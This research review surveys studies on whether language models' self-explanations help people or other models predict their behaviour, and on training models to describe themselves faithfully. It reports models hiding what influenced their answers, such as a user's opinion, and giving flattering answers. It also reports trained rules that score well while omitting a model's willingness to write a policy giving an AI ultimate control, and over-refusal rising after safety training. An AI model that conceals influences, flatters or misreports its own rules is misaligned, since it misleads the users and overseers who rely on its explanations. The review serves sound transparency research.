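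Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered binary questions, mostly based on tables of real data, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. The related question described another patient from the same table who differed in one or two respects. Five language models acted as observers. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model they were predicting, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%.

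The average includes some bad explanations. In 5–15% of cases, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least useful on such dilemmas (average NSG 6.0%) and most useful on diabetes diagnoses (42.8%).

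When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled observers more often if the related question changed the person's education or occupation, but not if it changed their race or sex. The models therefore did not seem to be hiding prejudice in general. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts.

A wrong prediction doesn't always mean the explanation was false. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, or change its answer because someone removed a comma. Mayne and colleagues estimated the first effect, but not sensitivity to wording, by repeatedly giving two models the same prompts. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0%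 for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the model's knowledge of itself by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. So another model that could see only the question and the answer could provide most of the benefit.

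### People gained less than models

Results with human observers are much less encouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers became much more confident in their predictions after reading GPT-4's explanations, but their accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, an NSG of about 5%.

The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that were variations on a question it had already answered. With the explanation, they made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be chance. They saw the explanation in a second round, so some of the improvement could also come from thinking about the question again. Accuracy improved most when the new question added background facts, rising from 76% to 82%. When GPT-3.5 had written the new question, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%.

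Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the new question, but misled readers when they included a plausible detail that didn't. In one case, an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction and conclude that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous.

The researchers gave the same kind of test to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. Part of this gain may come from the models guessing more often when given explanations, since they seem to have been free to decline to guess, while the volunteers had to answer. On the questions people had answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. A developer who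 relied on these models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

### Training the description or the behaviour

*Self-CTRL* turns the test into a training method. It has four steps:

1. The model describes how it handles a type of request, such as requests that involve discrimination. It writes several candidate rules.
2. Separately, and without seeing those rules, it responds to a particular request of that type.
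3. A scorer rates how well a rule and a response agree.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring rules more likely, the better-scoring responses more likely, or both.

The method trains the rules by comparing all the candidate rules with one fixed response, and trains the behaviour by comparing several candidate responses with one fixed rule. The model writes its rule and its response separately because, if it could see the response while writing the rule, it could just describe that one case.

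The researchers first tried this on imaginary coins, where they could measure agreement exactly. They named 100 coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to write sequences of flips for all of them. They also trained it to state the chance of heads for 50 of the coins. It learned to imitate the other 50 from flips alone, but the chances it stated for them poorly matched the flips it produced.

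They then used 40 of those coins for consistency training and kept 10 for testing. They used the log score to grade the model's stated probabilities against its own flips. If the model writes 70 heads in 100 flips, stating a 70% chance scores −0.61 per flip (using natural logarithms), while stating 50% scores −0.69 and stating 90% scores −0.76. The model therefore scores best when it states its own rate of heads, even if it has learned the coin's true chance imperfectly.

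R² measures how closely the stated chances match the flips. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are no more accurate than stating the average for every coin. On the 10 test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model trained directly on the true chances of the other 40 coins reached 0.62, so the model learned about as much from its own behaviour as it would have from the right answers. Ten coins is a small sample, though, and a chance of heads is far simpler than most things users want to know about an AI.

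### Rules for refusing requests

The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. The same Llama model wrote rules for when it would refuse requests in areas such as privacy, hate speech and dangerous activities. No formula can score how well a response matches a written rule, so the researchers prompted the original model to act as eight jurors with conflicting moral outlooks, each judging whether the response complied with the rule. A vague rule should divide the jurors, because each can interpret it differently.

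A model can also be consistent but useless, for example if it refuses everything and says so. So when training the behaviour, the researchers added a reward for engaging with requests that the rule didn't forbid. In early attempts, the model often gave the same principle, "be safe", for every type of request. Asking for specific criteria helped prevent this.

To test the rules, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each one and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept if the rule was true. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests that its rules implied it would refuse. After the researchers trained only the rules, it refused 92%, and it still accepted 99% of the requests that its rules allowed.

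Training the behaviour instead had its largest effect on safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to test whether a model can be made to comply, the model's failure rate fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. But its refusal rate on harmless requests from real conversations rose from 1% to 10%. Training the self-descriptions and the behaviour together reduced HarmBench failures to 3.5%.

Gemini also predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the model's rule. In this table, the accuracies with the rule can be calculated from the other two columns.

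| What the training changed | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | About 71% | −0.09 |
| The rules | 73.2% | About 95% | 0.81 |
| The behaviour | 78.5% | About 72% | −0.29 |

The researchers think behaviour training made the model easier to predict without its rules because the untrained rules were vague. Following them moved the model towards the cautious behaviour that Gemini would expect from any well-behaved assistant. The rules did not become more precise, and reading them still made Gemini's predictions worse. The negative NSG doesn't mean that the training failed. An AI that behaves as people already expect needs less explaining, which is good as long as the behaviour they expect is good.

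Training the rules can produce one that scores well but is irrelevant to the behaviour it should describe. In one test, the model had to describe how it handled requests about AI identity or human control over AI. After training, its rule was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or commit physical harm. It then agreed to write a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The rule and the response don't contradict each other, and the jury gave them a perfect score despite instructions to reject irrelevant rules. But a manager who read the rule would not learn that the model was willing to write such a policy.

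Narrow rules may also account for part of the rise from 36% to 92%. If a rule forbids only severe harm, the auditor will tend to write requests for severe harm, which the model probably already refused. The auditor had instructions to stay close to the rule's boundary, but some of its requests were fairly extreme, such as asking how to engineer a deadly virus.

The method also needs examples of both refusal and compliance. Another model, Qwen3-8B, accepted almost every request in the training data, so a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one, and its trained rules did little to improve the auditor's predictions. Similarly, feedback from the code evaluators who never noticed a vulnerability could not show how much they disliked vulnerabilities.

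### Training a model to admit what influenced it

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies the same idea to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the first model's answer to the version without it.

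If the simulator predicts incorrectly, the first model rewrites its reasoning to be open about the cue, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly or after ten attempts. Hase and Potts then train the model to produce reasoning that leads to correct predictions and to avoid reasoning that misleads. They repeat the process for up to six rounds.

This training doesn't teach the model to ignore cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut after their husband had said he wanted it, and says they think it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning noted the user's opinion but did not mention that it affected the answer. After training, the model reasoned that eating the donut would normally count as unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It gave the same flattering answer as before, but a reader could now see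 from the reasoning that the user's opinion had influenced it.

Hase and Potts measure success with the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator recognises that a cue changed the answer, and how often it recognises that a cue did not. A simulator that recognises 64% of the changed answers and all of the unchanged ones scores √(0.64 × 1) = 80%. A simulator that always predicts that the cue changed the answer scores zero, because its second rate is zero.

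This score rose by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On a set about logical inference, the simulator recognised 12% of the changed answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. With Qwen3-235B, training beat the best of several prompts requesting honest reasoning by 25 points.

The results were weaker for cues against an answer, such as a label marking it incorrect. Scores for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while scores for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts note that language models have often handled negation poorly.

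Results were also weak for more varied questions, such as the same question about a different material or with "most" changed to "least". On these, the simulator's accuracy improved by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, that gain didn't come from the reasoning, because a simulator that saw only the answers improved too. As with *Self-CTRL*, the training had made the behaviour more predictable. Training on cues didn't help with the varied questions, or vice versa. The model seems to have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than to describe itself accurately in general.

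### Causes that nobody planted

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance what might have influenced a model. *Would this change your answer?* therefore used an AI to search for odd behaviour, mostly in responses to prompts from real conversations, and to run experiments to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving its output as numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code used "max" and "min" as names for two numbers that were not a maximum and a minimum. When the investigating AI renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

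The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on two tasks. In one, the model answered yes or no when asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. In the other, it explained the behaviour in its own words.

The yes-or-no training improved both models' performance on new conversations, on prompts from a different source, and on planted cues that the training had not included. After training, they could tell which changes mattered about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversation.

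This skill doesn't appear to come from introspection. After training on the experiments about Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did after the same training. The reverse was also true. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but they compared untrained explanations on a different task, and some of the models they tested could draw on private reasoning that the outside model never saw.

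After training on free explanations, the model's explanations helped weak observers such as Gemma-3-12B but misled strong ones such as Opus 4.8. Before training, they had made no difference to either.

Results on planted cues suggest that the smaller model went wrong by learning to give plausible causes without learning to tell when they were the real ones. When users added their opinion to a story about a personal conflict, the trained Qwen3-8B cited that opinion as the reason for its verdict in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and in 82% of the cases where it had made little or no difference. The larger model did better, correctly stating whether the cue was responsible in 68% of cases across both kinds of planted cue, up from 59%. Opus 4.8 was correct in 64%.

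These findings are consistent with the gains Mayne and colleagues measured, because the tasks differ. A patient's record has a short list of facts, and an explanation only has to identify the ones that mattered. A long conversation contains many possible causes, and a confident explanation can point to the wrong one. A strong observer who could have worked out the right cause may then believe the explanation instead.

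Tools that read a model's activations did not solve the problem either. The researchers gave Opus 4.8 three such tools to help it predict Gemma-3-27B's behaviour. Opus rated a real effect above a false one 81.4% of the time without the tools, and between 80.8% and 81.2% of the time with them. The tools often showed that Gemma had represented both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never that one led to the other.

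### When the observer ignores the explanation

A language model acting as an observer may not need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* had models predict how small programs would classify texts, for example by profession or emotion. It used texts chosen so that the program misclassified half of them. An observer that classified every text correctly would therefore match the program 50% of the time.

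Yet on several sets of texts, an observer matched the program more than 70% of the time knowing only the names of the categories, without seeing any explanations or examples of the program's behaviour. To score 70%, it must have matched at least 40% of the program's mistakes, presumably because it found the same texts confusing. Explanations changed few of its predictions, though they helped more clearly on harder texts, where the observer could not do the task so easily by itself.

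A small improvement from an explanation is therefore hard to interpret. The explanation may be uninformative, or the observer may have ignored an explanation that would have helped someone who knew less.

Hiding the names of the categories stops the observer from relying on them, but it can also reward explanations that only reveal the names. When the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation just listed which name belonged to which label and contained nothing about how the program made decisions. The researchers recommend including such an explanation in every test of this kind, as a baseline that a real explanation should beat. They also recommend using several observers and tasks that a model can't easily solve from general knowledge.

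Training could reward a similar shortcut. In the donut example, the model's reasoning states the answer it would have given without the cue, so the simulator only has to copy it. Such reasoning is useful to a user who wants to know about flattery, but it does little to help predict how the model would answer a different question. This may be one reason training on cues did not carry over to more varied questions.

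The experiments with small programs used observers with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so stronger observers might make better use of explanations. The explanations were also not descriptions that an AI had learned to give of itself.

### Who made the predictions

Only one of these six studies measured how well people could predict an AI, and it did not train the AI's explanations.

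| Study | Trained to describe itself? | Who made the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | No | Five language models |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | No | 28 people and two language models |
| *Self-CTRL* | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Flash in the test of rules, a formula for the coins |
| Hase and Potts | Yes | Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3 |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Yes | Five language models |
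| *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* | No | Four language models |

So none of the three training studies shows that its method improves people's predictions of the AI's behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from Band and colleagues and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who trained models to express confidence and found that people could then better judge which answers to believe. But those people judged whether an answer was right, not what the AI would do in a new situation.

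People might gain more from trained descriptions than language models do. Someone who has never used an AI assistant could learn from a rule describing behaviour that Gemini would already predict from a typical assistant. But people might also gain less, as the volunteers did from GPT-4's explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found an AI's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. If training makes descriptions more specific and confident without making them more accurate, users could become more certain of a false belief about the AI.

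In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could show participants the 400 borderline requests from *Self-CTRL*, give a random half of the participants the model's trained rules, and compare how well the two groups predict its responses. A third group could read the untrained rules, which would separate the effect of the training from the effect of having any rules to read.
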